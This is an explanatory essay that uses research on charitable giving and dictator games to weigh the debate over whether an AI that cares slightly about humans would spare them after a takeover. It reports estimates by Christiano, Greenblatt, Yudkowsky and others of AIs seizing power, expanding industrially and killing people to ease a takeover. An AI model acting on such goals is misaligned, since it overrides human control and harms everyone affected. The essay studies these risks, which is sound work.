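# Human evidence on how weak motives fare beside dominant goals, and what it suggests about AI

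## What a weak motive is and how its share can be measured

A weak motive is one that a person really has but that counts for little against their main goals. Most people have several. They drop coins in a collecting tin, keep small promises that nobody would hold them to, and carry a spider outside when it would be quicker to step on it, while a career or a family takes nearly all of their time and money. Economists and psychologists have studied such behaviour for decades, mostly without AI in mind. Writers on AI now draw on this research in a dispute about what a very powerful AI would do if it cared about humans only slightly. Some expect it to use a small part of its resources to keep people alive and well, much as a busy person gives a little to charity. Others expect that such slight concern would not benefit humans at all.

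A founder might work eighty hours a week on her company and give 1% of her income to charity. Her company is her dominant goal, the one that takes most of her attention and resources. Her giving matches the worldwide average for 2025, according to *Donor Insights*, the Charities Aid Foundation's summary of survey results. Europeans gave 0.6% of their income on average and Africans gave 1.6%.

Her giving 1% doesn't show how much she cares about the people she helps. She may care about them only a little. She may care a good deal but give 1% because the cause needs no more, or because she set up a standing order years ago and forgot it. Or she may hardly care at all and give because a colleague asks her to every December. Her bank statement would look the same in each case. The differences would appear only if something changed, for instance if she sold the company for fifty million dollars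 or the colleague left.

### Weight and share

The *weight* of a motive is how much it counts in an agent's preferences. Nobody can observe it directly, so an outsider has to infer it from what the agent gives up for what. It also has no unit of its own. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) note in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* the standard result in utility theory that multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number changes none of its choices. The strength of a preference therefore only has meaning relative to the agent's other preferences. When we call the founder's concern for strangers weak, we are comparing it with her concern for her company, not with her neighbours' generosity.

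A motive's *share* is the fraction of the agent's resources that it actually receives. An accountant could calculate it without knowing what the founder wants.

A motive's share of what a person spends or chooses need not match its strength. Someone who cares 1% as much about strangers as about her company won't necessarily spend 1% as much on them. A man who likes coffee slightly better than tea may drink coffee every morning of his life, so that his liking for tea, though nearly as strong, has a share of zero. A very strong motive can also have a small share. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* observes that almost anyone would lie, cheat or steal if there were no other way to eat, yet hunger is now fairly cheap to satisfy, and people who have eaten can turn to other things.

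Two further ideas explain most of the gap. A goal has *diminishing returns* when each further unit spent on it adds less value than the one before. If the founder's first million does far more for her company than her tenth, a point may come at which a dollar does more by her own lights in a stranger's hands, even though she cares about strangers much less. If her company could absorb every dollar equally well, that point might never come. (Economists put this into formulas, in which the rate at which returns fall matters as much as the weight.)

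A *satiable motive* is one that limited resources can fully satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom give deliberately trivial examples for digital minds: a preference that at least fourteen stars exist, or that somebody presses a particular red button at least once. After one press, more resources add nothing. Human motives can be similar, though less tidy. Suppose the founder only wants her local food bank to stay open, which takes $3,000 a year of her money. That is 1% of an income of $300,000 but 0.01% of an income of $30 million, and either way she has done all she wanted. A falling share can therefore mean either that a motive has lost out or that it is fully satisfied, and we can't tell which from the percentage alone.

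Economists usually estimate the weight of a motive with the dictator game, an experiment in which one person divides money with another who has no say. In modified versions, the experimenter changes how much the other person receives for each dollar the divider gives up, which helps to separate how much people favour themselves from how much they care about equal payoffs. In *How Did Distributional Preferences Change During the Great Recession?*, Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv (2015) ran identical games during the boom before the recession and again during the recession. Subjects exposed to the recession were more selfish, meaning that they put more weight on their own payoff, and they put more emphasis on the total payoff relative to equality. If that is right, hard times change the measured weight as well as what people can afford to give, and a weight estimated in one economic climate may be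 a poor guide to the next.

Caring only slightly about the right thing is also different from caring about something that merely resembles it. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, draws this distinction, arguing that an AI with partly human-like values need not have human values at a low weight that would guide it once its other values were satisfied. The founder's case doesn't raise this problem, since nobody doubts that her money goes to people and does them good, but the problem remains open for an AI.

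### A share of what, and how stable

The founder gives 1% of her income, but much smaller shares of her wealth and time. If she earns $200,000 and also holds stock worth $20 million, her yearly gift of $2,000 is one ten-thousandth of her wealth. She also spends less than 1% of her working week on charity, which would be 48 minutes. If she spends twenty minutes once a year filling in the form, that is about one part in twelve thousand of her working time. The share of her attention may matter most, because a motive that never comes to mind when she is deciding gets neither money nor time, whatever its weight.

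A *stable share* is one that stays about the same as circumstances change. Four kinds of change matter for the comparison with AI.

Wealth is the obvious one. If the founder becomes a hundred times richer and still gives 1%, her share is stable in this respect. If she keeps giving $2,000, the amount is stable but her share falls. In real data, a large amount can be a small share. According to Charity Times' *Proportion of income given to charities by donors falls, research finds*, an article on CAF's survey of local giving in the UK, Kensington and Bayswater gave the most of any area in 2025, an estimated £41.7 million, but that was only 0.29% of average income there. Residents of Sheffield Hallam gave 1.6%. Because this compares different people in different places, it doesn't show what a Sheffield donor would do with a Kensington income.

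The price of helping, which is what the giver must give up to provide one unit of benefit, can also change. Tax relief or an employer's matching scheme lowers it. If the price doubles, a founder with a stable share still gives 1% even though her money does half as much good. Another donor might give more to keep the amount of help constant, and a third might stop because she decides that helping is no longer worth the price.

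Giving also changes over time. In the UK, it fell from 1.1% of income in 2024 to 0.9% in 2025, according to the same Charity Times article. Worldwide, 61% of people gave something in 2025, down from 64% the year before, according to CAF's *World Giving Report reveals factors that increase generosity to good causes* (2026). These drops are modest. But because some people may stop giving each year while others start, even a steady average would not prove much about whether a weak motive lasts within one agent.

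Finally, a motive's share can depend on an audience. A person who gives only when others will hear of it is motivated by reputation, and the benefit to recipients is a side effect. To test for this, a researcher can ensure that neither the recipient nor anyone else learns who gave. Even then, the giver may be motivated by wanting to think well of herself. In *Social Preferences*, a review of the economic literature, Fehr and Charness (2025) treat both self-image and social image as possible sources of generous behaviour.

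A share may pass some of these tests and fail others. The forgotten standing order, for example, runs for years without anyone seeing it, but it would not increase if its owner became a billionaire.

### Shard theory and the link to AI

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, gives one reason to think that human motives bear on AI. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the research centre where Turner worked, explains the theory with the example of a friendship. When a friend smiles, the brain's reward centre activates, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. Over time the person acquires a "shard", a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those that formed it. On this view, a person's values are a collection of many such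 shards, with no single goal behind them. Developers also train many AI systems by reinforcement. On AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety, the host Daniel Filan introduced shard theory as a perspective that focuses on what AI training and human learning within a lifetime have in common. If training likewise leaves an AI with many values, a concern for humans may be one small value among them.

An overview titled *Shard Theory* predicts that an AI's shards, once sophisticated enough, would in effect negotiate, and that even a small share for the human-friendly ones would be worth a great deal. It also offers a reason why a value might last. A student who dislikes his egoistic streak may turn down a top law school that would feed it, while his other values still control the choice. The same theory covers less reassuring behaviour, such as that of a drinker who carefully avoids the bar but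 binges once alcohol is in front of him. If human values depend this much on context, it is hard to tell caring a little from responding to a request. The founder's concern for strangers, for example, might be real but have a practical effect only in December, when the form arrives.

The overview says shard theory probably won't work out, though it considers the rival accounts of learned values poorly supported too. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, by a writer who finds the approach promising, says that nobody has a way to quantify the theory's concepts. This is a serious gap here because shard theory can make it plausible that an AI would have a weak concern for humans, but it cannot predict whether that concern would receive a thousandth of the AI's resources or none.

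The important difference here is between a tiny share and none. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping humans alive would take well under a billionth of the resources a very powerful AI could eventually reach. The founder's 1% is ten million times larger than a billionth. An AI could be vastly less generous than she is and still devote enough, provided its share did not dwindle as its resources grew.

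But human evidence doesn't cover shares anywhere near as small as a billionth. For a person on $100,000 a year, a billionth of income is a hundredth of a cent. People round sums that small to zero or never think of them, so they don't make decisions about them. The Redwood notes concede that attention is a similar problem, since people and organisations almost never do a good job of carrying out extremely small priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to the rest of what they are doing. It is unclear whether an AI would have the same trouble, since it might have attention to spare.

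### Kinds of evidence

Experiments offer the most control. A researcher can set the price of giving, hide the giver's identity and repeat the same choice under different conditions, so experiments are the best source on how much weight a motive carries. They have also established, about as firmly as anything in this field, that such motives exist. Fehr and Charness conclude that a large majority of people have some kind of social preference and that the purely self-interested are a minority. But a laboratory game presents the subject with another person and asks for a decision. Outside the laboratory, the founder has to think of the stranger unprompted, in the middle of an eighty-hour week, and the game cannot measure whether she would. The sums are also usually small, and a session lasts only an hour or so.

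Giving records, such as tax returns and large surveys, cover real money, long periods and a wide range of incomes, so they are the natural place to check whether the share people give stays stable as wealth grows. They record that share, but the motive behind it has to be guessed. CAF calculates its worldwide figures for the share of income given from the take-home pay and donations reported by more than 60,000 people in 105 countries, who may misremember both or exaggerate their generosity. The total also mixes largely unrelated motives, since on average 41% of the value of donations went directly to people in need, 38% to charities and 21% to religious organisations. Correlations in such data are suggestive at best. People give 1.7% of their income on average in countries where more than 80% feel a strong sense of belonging to their local community, compared with 0.6% where fewer than half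 do. Belonging may make people generous, but it is just as possible that poverty, religion or the lack of a welfare state produces both.

Field studies fall somewhere between the two. Researchers change one thing in an ordinary setting, such as whether a collector stands at one door of a shop or at both, and count what people do. People are spending their own money and usually don't know they are being studied, so the results come closer to everyday behaviour than a game can. This makes field studies especially good at separating concern for others from a response to being asked. But they seldom follow the same person for long, so they may miss a shopper who walks past the collector today and gives at home tomorrow.

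## Two opposed predictions for an AI that cares slightly

Most of the argument over whether an AI's slight concern for humans would help them took place from 2023 onwards, in blog posts and their comments. The two camps start from the same scenario, a takeover in which AIs that act against their developers' intentions end up with effectively all power, and both call it a disaster. Neither expects humanity to keep more than a small fraction of the resources it might otherwise have had. They disagree about whether the AI would use even that fraction for people, and about whether people would like the result.

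### The case for a small share

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AIs to want what their makers intend), argued in 2023 that a weak motive would still get a share. He was replying to an essay by Soares. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, a 2024 forum post, reprints their exchange. Christiano used "kindness" narrowly, to mean caring about whatever weak agents happen to exist and about their getting what they want. His argument required only a tiny amount of it, enough for a trivial effort on behalf of a weaker species.

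Christiano was confident that humans, collectively, would devote much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of weak agents. He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that an AI would devote less than a trillionth. To him, this meant they expected AIs to be a million times less kind than the only smart minds anyone has observed, and he wanted to know why. He offered no data for the millionth, which was his own judgement. It is a small share, ten cents a year for someone who earns $100,000. But what people give to other people, like the founder's 1%, doesn't confirm his estimate, because his weak agents include cows, and how people treat cows is a harder case.

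Christiano next argued that a messy mind, with many preferences that arose more or less separately, has more chances to include some kindness. Suppose, for illustration, that a mind has a thousand preferences and each has a 0.5% chance of being kind. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is kind is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99%. If either all of them are kind or none are, the chance is still 0.5%. So the argument works only if the preferences are fairly independent, as Christiano recognised, and it isn't obvious that a single training process would make them so.

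He also argued that selection would do almost nothing to remove tiny amounts of kindness, because a mind that gives away a trillionth of its resources is very nearly as competitive as one that gives away nothing. (A fierce race between AIs could change this by making it a serious disadvantage to spare humans.) Whether an AI has a trace of kindness would therefore depend mostly on quirks in how its mind formed.

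Christiano considered the objection that humans find kindness natural only because they happen to have it. He thought this would be a fair complaint about art, since a species that liked art might well ask whether its AI would like art too. But he thought any evolved creature that built a powerful AI would wonder whether the AI would be kind to it, so humans aren't asking about kindness just because they are kind.

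Yudkowsky had a different objection, that human kindness came from a series of accidents, including the need to trade favours, the use of empathy to model other people, and religion. Christiano counted about ten and drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if ten separate things each push a species towards kindness, other minds will probably have some of their own. He suggested that an AI is pushed that way by training that rewards it for doing what people like, and by learning through close imitation of humans. *Niceness is unnatural*, an earlier essay, by contrast argues that human niceness is full of specific detail, and that a very different mind would fill in the details differently and probably end up with something humans wouldn't recognise as nice. Both sides are reasoning from one example, and it is hard to see how more thought about evolution could settle the disagreement.

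Christiano found one counterargument compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly stupid, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If that training included enough cases in which kindness was a serious liability, the AI would eventually stop being kind. He concluded that such arguments might bring the chance of slight kindness down to 50% or somewhat lower, but not to nearly zero. He also thought an AI takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people.

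His measure of kindness has a weakness. He informally described kindness as the share of its resources an agent would spend on weak agents, the weight it gives that part of its preferences, or the fraction of its inner "subagents" that are kind. The founder's case shows that the share of resources and the weight can differ greatly.

### Greenblatt's estimates

In Redwood Research's 2025 notes on takeover, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that keeping humans alive would take less than a billionth of the resources an AI could eventually reach. He based this on how long the AI would have to delay its expansion. An AI that expanded its industry at full speed would kill everyone as a by-product, perhaps by boiling the oceans. To prevent that, it could pause long enough to move people into shelters, which he thought would probably delay it by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. Scanning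 people's brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth, though many people would call that death.

He put the chance that an AI would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive at about 85%, and the chance that a small motivation wouldn't be enough at 20%. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered greatly to it, or be competing so hard with other AIs in industry that it couldn't spare the resources. It might also simply never act on the motivation. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives 0.68, or roughly a 70% chance that the motivation is present and sufficient.

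That 70% offers limited comfort, because a small motivation protects people only from careless expansion. It probably wouldn't stop an AI from killing people when doing so made the takeover easier, and it wouldn't outweigh an active wish to kill them. Counting those dangers, Greenblatt expected around half of all living people to die in a takeover and gave a 25% chance of human extinction. The survivors would have no power over the future and might live in shelters on a ruined planet.

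Levin was more pessimistic, and in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026) he put expected deaths given a takeover at about 89%. He argued that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, which would give the AI a reason to exterminate them. He thought it unlikely that an AI would care enough to disarm humanity gently but not enough to mind killing billions by accident.

Greenblatt's 85% also includes cases in which an AI keeps humans alive because someone else would give it something in return. The other party might be an alien civilisation that the AI meets later, or a distant agent with which it makes an "acausal" trade, a bargain in which each party predicts what the other would do although they never communicate. In the comments on Redwood Research's notes, he later gave about a 35% chance that the AI itself would care enough to spend more than one part in ten billion on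 keeping humans alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would provide the incentive, assuming that the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. (He also put slight kindness at roughly 50%, so these are loose guesses.) Evidence about human generosity bears mainly on the AI's own caring, so 35% or perhaps 50% is the more relevant figure for a comparison with people.

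He had also become a little less optimistic by then, and thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity.

One reader of the Redwood Research notes put the chance that the AI itself would care at only 1%. The reader argued that if developers had managed to make an AI care about actual humans, it probably wouldn't have taken over, so a takeover is evidence that it doesn't care. This is a good argument against strong concern, but it is less convincing against slight concern, which could easily be too weak to prevent a takeover. Replying to a similar comment, Greenblatt said that a small preference like this was reasonably likely to appear even if developers made no serious effort at alignment beyond what was commercially expedient.

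### The case for no share

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky disputes the claim that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, often make this argument. Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up that fraction of its energy to leave a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77, the same fraction of his fortune, and writes that Arnault would refuse.

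Yudkowsky says explicitly that he means the analogy to show only that a powerful mind won't give up even a small part of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in. He isn't claiming that Arnault has never done any good. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie if he wanted to, and whether he wants to matters far more than his $170 billion. The analogy therefore applies to an AI with no concern for humans, and leaves open what an AI with slight concern would do.

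Arnault's giving makes him an awkward example for Yudkowsky's side. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, which one of them estimated at around 0.1% of his wealth. That is more than a million times the fraction that Earth would need. But he chose the causes, such as the rebuilding of Notre-Dame, and the stranger asking for $77 still gets nothing. One commenter thought humans would be no more special to an AI than that stranger is to Arnault. Another replied that humans would only be asking to keep something they already have, which seems easier to grant than a gift.

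Yudkowsky also argues that an AI would want every last bit of sunlight. If training leaves it with a jumble of a hundred goals, he says, at least one could probably always use a little more energy, and one is enough to make the AI want to enclose the Sun. Having more goals makes a kind one more likely, as Christiano argues about messy minds, but it also makes it more likely that the AI has one that can always use more resources. A single mind could easily have both, and its treatment of humans would then depend on how it divided its resources between them.

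A commenter on Redwood Research's notes thought Greenblatt was wrong to infer that an AI that cares slightly about something would give it a slight percentage of its resources. Suppose the AI has to give up one galaxy to spare Earth. That may be only a billionth of the galaxies it can reach, but it is still a hundred billion stars, and the AI has other uses for them. The commenter compared this to buying fruit. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents eats only peaches, rather than giving 1% of her pantry to apples. Even if she likes some variety, she may stop at her five favourite fruits, and apples are her tenth. She would buy apples only if peaches had steeply diminishing returns for her, or if she wanted variety for its own sake. The commenter thought failure was the normal case, whereas Greenblatt had treated it as the exception, with a 20% chance. On the commenter's view,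 slight caring would matter only if the AI had some extra mechanism for it.

The same commenter raised a problem about long plans. An AI might choose with some randomness, picking the options it values more highly more often. For illustration, such an AI might preserve Earth one time in ten when offered a single choice. But if preserving Earth takes ten steps and the AI chooses afresh at each step, the chance that it completes all ten is one in ten billion. The AI could therefore express concern when asked a quick question and almost never carry out a plan that depends on that concern.

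Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he meant caring enough to give up between a trillionth and a billionth of one's resources, and that he wasn't assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. He would call the shopper's attitude to apples a slight preference. The difference appears when an agent learns how rich it is. An agent with relative caring will still give up a billionth of its resources after learning that a billionth is a whole galaxy, while an agent with absolute caring will give up only a fixed amount of value for human survival and will refuse to give up a galaxy. Greenblatt predicted the relative kind. He accepted that an AI which cared only about the final arrangement of matter in the universe would have no reason to spare humans. But he argued that people often aren't like that, and that even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions by the total good they do,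 probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

This reply is partly true by definition. If caring slightly means being willing to spend a billionth, then an AI that cares slightly will spend a billionth, and the dispute is over how likely such caring is. The galaxy example is more helpful, but it mainly shows that people refuse to kill. That refusal may be quite a strong motive, and it limits how people pursue their goals without necessarily requiring them to give any money away. It doesn't follow that someone with a weak wish to help would keep giving the same share of a growing fortune. The founder would surely refuse to have a stranger killed for the sake of her company, but she might still give the same $2,000 a year after selling it.

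The commenter was not persuaded and wrote that relative caring makes sense for humans, and for a mind that works like a parliament of subagents, but fits badly with generic agents produced by reinforcement learning. Another commenter thought Greenblatt was relying on something like people's insensitivity to scale, which a more capable mind would probably lose. Greenblatt still found it plausible that a superintelligence would have some preferences with diminishing returns, or some that concern more than the final arrangement of matter.

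It may also be wrong to treat the AIs that people build as generic. Among the replies in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, Roger Dearnaley argued that a language model learns to imitate human writing, so an AI built on one should start with roughly the human range of kindness, which later training could raise or lower. Another contributor objected that such a model can produce kind words without having a preference for being kind, whereas a person's kind words usually come from that preference. If that is right, an AI could closely resemble humans in conversation and we could still know little about what it would do with a galaxy.

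### Concern that helps nobody

Soares also doubted that an AI would help humans in the right way, even if it set aside a small budget for them. In his exchange with Christiano, he granted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the preferences of existing weak agents in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future.

His reason is that preferences interact. Soares said that he might pay $5 to have all the world's fish get what they want. But if the same $5 could get him fish that got what they wanted and also eventually learned the meaning of friendship, he would spend it on that and nothing on the original, modest wish, because the alternative would serve more of his own values. If Anyone Builds It applies the same reasoning to conservation. People who want to preserve nature would probably, given the power, edit out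 the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to make some edits too.

The other difficulty is that "free people getting what they want" can mean many things. An AI might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or decide that nearly all animals count equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, which are the most numerous. If Anyone Builds It offers these as illustrations, not predictions. They show that an AI could sincerely use all the resources it sets aside for humans to give them what they want, and still leave them no better off.

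Christiano thought this misrepresented how helping works. When ordinary people try to help some creature and find that it hates what they are doing, they try something else. They can tell that it doesn't want to be killed without having a perfect theory of its interests, and respecting others often means letting them decide for themselves. Soares replied that he worried less about help people would openly reject than about people with inconsistent preferences who agree to each step and end up somewhere they would never have chosen at the start.

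Both of them may be right, but about different outcomes. Christiano makes a strong argument against the idea that slight concern would lead an AI to kill the people it was trying to help, but a weaker one against a slow drift into a life they would once have found horrible. The exchange led Soares to give somewhat more weight to the possibility that an AI would keep existing people around and warp them instead of killing them. He said Christiano's argument plausibly supported this to a threshold of at least 1 in 1,000.

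Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that kindness towards existing beings would survive much reflection. He argued that as a mind understood more, it might decide that kindness had never been about whoever happened to be alive, and prefer to create beings it found more worthy of concern. He compared this to how modern people stopped caring about sky gods because the concept no longer made sense to them, not because they had become harsher. Greenblatt found it implausible that humans would reach this conclusion. He expected most people, on reflection, to want to preserve those who wished to go on living. There is no direct evidence of how a person's values would change over a thousand years of reflection, so this part of the dispute is largely guesswork.

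### Where the predictions part

The two predictions differ on eight points, and researchers can look for evidence about most of them in people.

The fruit example depends on the shape of preferences, especially whether the dominant goal has diminishing returns. When the founder gives away money that her company could have used, it would help to know whether the company's returns are falling or whether she doesn't weigh giving against the company's needs.

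We can test how much people care about one goal relative to another by looking at how they divide their money as they get richer. Greenblatt's prediction requires that a person who cares slightly about something still give it a share of her wealth when she turns out to be enormously rich. His critics expect her to notice what that money could do for her main goal. No human fortune has grown by anything like the factor that an AI's resources might. Still, if the share fell steadily as people got richer, that would count against Greenblatt, unless their weak motives could be fully satisfied and already had been.

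After a takeover, there might also be nobody left whose opinion mattered to the AI. If people give mainly because someone asks or might find out, their giving is poor evidence for what an unwatched AI would do. Christiano's argument depends on people helping even when no one is looking.

A weak motive can fail to affect behavior without being outweighed, because the main goal can suppress it. Greenblatt's AI that never gets round to saving anyone is an extreme case. For humans, the question is whether people absorbed in one aim still notice chances to help with little effort, and whether they act on them.

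A weak motive might also be exhausted by use. An AI would have to keep sparing humans through a very long series of decisions, and if each good deed made the next less likely, even a generous start would not last. Commitment could instead protect the motive. An AI that decided once to set Earth aside, and didn't reopen the question, would avoid the commenter's problem with long plans. In people, a standing order or a pledge may work similarly, provided the person doesn't cancel it when it becomes expensive.

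Soares and Christiano disagree most about whether an AI's help would suit its recipients. Spending money on another creature doesn't show that the creature would have chosen what was bought. The useful human cases are therefore those in which the recipients are weak, very different from their helpers, and unable to object easily.

The remaining key question is whether the human evidence applies to AI. Even if people pass every other test, Soares could still be right if their generosity comes from something that an AI lacks. A pattern has a fair chance of carrying over if any agent with several goals and diminishing returns would show it, but a much smaller chance if it comes from embarrassment or from people's poor sense of very large numbers.

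## How a weight turns into a share

A shopper who values peaches a hundred times as much as apples buys no apples, yet the founder may care a hundred times as much about her company as about strangers and still give strangers 1%. They differ in how willing they are to trade one thing for the other. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma), which is how readily an agent moves spending from one goal to another when their costs differ. An agent with a σ of zero keeps the two in fixed proportion whatever they cost, while one with a very high σ spends nearly everything on whichever gives more value for the money.

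### From weight to spending

Suppose the founder divides her money between her own uses, s, which for her mostly means the company, and a cause she cares about slightly, c. One unit of c costs p dollars, and the cause has a weight w between 0 and 1. Economists often describe such preferences with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

U = [(1 − w)·s^ρ + w·c^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

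She has divided her money as well as she can when one more dollar would add the same amount on either side. A dollar of own use adds an amount proportional to (1 − w)·s^(ρ−1). A dollar for the cause buys 1/p units, so it adds an amount proportional to w·c^(ρ−1)/p. Setting the two equal and solving for c/s gives (w/((1 − w)p))^σ, and multiplying by p turns this into a ratio of spending:

pc/s = (w/(1 − w))^σ · p^(1−σ)

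The cause's share of the whole budget is this ratio divided by one plus the ratio. If p = 1, the last factor disappears. The table gives the shares for weights of 1% and one billionth. Greenblatt thought keeping humans alive would take less than one billionth of an AI's resources.

| σ | Share at a weight of 1% | Share at a weight of one billionth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | about 9% | about 0.003% |
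| 1 | 1% | one billionth |
| 2 | about 0.01% | a billionth of a billionth |
| Perfect substitutes | 0 | 0 |

The share equals the weight only when σ = 1, and then it does so at any price. The matching law in psychology, by which animals divide their effort in proportion to reward, is a similar pattern. The founder's 1% is therefore compatible with very different degrees of caring. She would give 1% at a weight of about 0.01% if her σ is 0.5, or at a weight of about 9% if it is 2.

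In the first row, where σ is zero, the weight makes no difference. The agent wants the cause to have exactly as much as it has itself, so even the slightest concern leads it to hand over half, which nobody in the dispute about AI expects.

The last row is the shopper's case. When two goals are perfect substitutes, the function becomes (1 − w)s + wc, and each further dollar spent on a goal adds the same value however much the agent has already spent on it. The best choice is then a *corner solution*, in which the agent spends everything on one goal. At a weight of 1%, the founder would give nothing if a unit of help cost more than 1/99 of a unit of own use, and everything if it cost less. At equal prices, the founder would give nothing even at a weight of 49%.

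When the price of helping rises, an agent with a σ below 1 spends more on the cause, because it wants to keep up the amount of help, while an agent with a σ above 1 spends less. Making help very cheap can therefore greatly increase the share that an agent with a high σ gives to a weak motive. With a weight of 1% and a σ of 2, cutting the price to a hundredth of its original level raises the share from 0.01% to about 1%.

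In an experiment, both sides of the formula are in money, so a weight of 1% has a clear meaning. The formula is harder to apply to an AI because help for humans has no natural unit. One could count it in lives, years of life or fractions of humanity. Unless σ is exactly 1, changing the unit changes the weight as well as the price, even though the spending stays the same. Saying that an AI gives humans a weight of one billionth is therefore incomplete without the units used for both sides of the formula.

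### Shares that change with wealth

The founder's total wealth doesn't appear in the spending ratio, so with CES preferences she gives the same share at every level of wealth. This is an assumption built into the function, not a finding about people. With two other kinds of preferences, the share changes with wealth.

In the first, her utility is s + a·ln c. A further dollar for the company always adds 1 to her utility, while a further dollar for the cause adds a/(pc), which falls as she gives more. She stops giving when the two are equal, at pc = a. If a is $2,000, she gives $2,000 whether she earns $200,000 or $20 million, so her share is 1% at the lower income and 0.01% at the higher one. The share approaches zero as she gets richer, although she cares as much as before.

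This is the absolute caring that Greenblatt contrasted with the relative kind. Whether it would protect anyone depends on whether the AI must give up more to help as its prospects grow. Shelters and food for eight billion people take a fixed amount of resources, which an AI with a large enough *a* would provide however rich it became. A delay would lose the AI a fraction of everything it could eventually reach, so the loss grows with the AI's prospects and eventually exceeds any fixed amount.

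In the second case, the dominant goal can be fully satisfied. If the company can use at most $10 million and the founder has $50 million, a further dollar for the company is worth nothing to her, while a dollar for strangers is still worth a little. She gives strangers the remaining $40 million, or 80% of her money, whether her weight on helping them is 10% or one billionth. But this holds only if she wants nothing else. If she also always wants more vineyards, and prefers a dollar's worth of vineyard to a dollar's worth of help, she may spend the $40 million on vineyards instead. Yudkowsky's point that at least one goal in a hundred can probably always use more energy applies here.

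Human survival may also be closer to all-or-nothing than to the divisible good that these formulas assume, since half the necessary shelters wouldn't keep everyone half alive. Suppose an AI's returns never diminish, and that human survival is worth a fraction V of everything else it could have. It will provide for survival whenever V is larger than the fraction of its resources that survival requires. If that fraction is one billionth, an AI with a V of 1% will provide for survival, and one with a V of one ten-billionth won't. The shape of the AI's preferences then matters much less than the size of V and whether V shrinks when the AI finds out how much more it could have.

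### What people do when the price of giving changes

Researchers can estimate a person's σ from modified dictator games played at several prices of giving. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, did this with 176 economics students. Each student made eight decisions, or eleven in the last session, about how to split 40 to 100 tokens with another, anonymous student. A token was worth one to four points to whoever got it, and a point was worth ten cents. In one decision, a token was worth three points to the student dividing the tokens and one point to the other student, and another decision reversed these values. The experimenters then paid out one decision chosen at random.

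They first checked whether the choices were consistent enough to be described by a weight. GARP, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, rules out circular choices. For example, if a student picks split A when she could have had split B, she shouldn't pick B in another decision where she could have had A with tokens left over. Eighteen students broke this or a closely related rule, but only three did so by more than a trivial amount. When simulated students made the eight decisions at random, 78% broke the rules.

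Passing the consistency test is weaker evidence of weighing than it may seem, because a student who keeps everything or always splits equally passes automatically, whether or not she weighs anything up. But the consistency extends to giving within families. In *For Love or Reward?*, 91% of subjects satisfied GARP when giving to their parents and 89% when giving to strangers.

About 23% of Andreoni and Miller's students kept every token, 14% always equalized the two payoffs, and 6% maximized the combined payoff by giving each token to whoever would earn more from it. The researchers assigned everyone else to the nearest of these types, which brought the totals to 47% selfish, 30% equalizing and 22% maximizing the combined payoff.

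Andreoni and Miller estimated the CES function for the students who fitted a type only loosely. The values of σ were 2.64 for the loosely selfish, 0.74 for the loosely equalizing and 3.02 for the loosely efficiency-seeking. The loosely selfish put a weight of 24% on the other person, but the fitted function implies that they give only about 5% at equal prices. The efficiency-seekers put more weight on the other person than the equalizers did (42% against 35%), but by the same calculation they give less at equal prices (28% against 38%). These estimates from real choices show shares that differ from the weights in the direction the formula predicts.

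Under the CES function, nobody minds the other person having more, so it can't account for one result. In an additional task, 34 students could lower the value of every token, which cost both people money. Eight did so at least once, mostly when the other person was due to receive far more than they were. An agent can evidently put a negative weight on someone else's gains, at least when that person is getting more.

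*Individual Preferences for Giving* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2007) replaced the questionnaire with a graph on a computer screen. Each subject saw a line of possible payoffs for herself and another person and clicked on the one she wanted, fifty times with different lines. Fifty choices are enough to estimate a separate weight and σ for each person instead of pooling people into types. The 76 subjects, recruited at Berkeley, kept 79% of the tokens on average. Their consistency score averaged 0.90, where 1 means that no choice contradicts another. These figures appear in *How Did the Great Recession Impact Social Preferences?* (Fisman, Jakiela and Kariv, 2013), a draft of the recession study, which used these subjects as its boom-time group. Subjects who played a nearly identical game in 2011 kept 87%.

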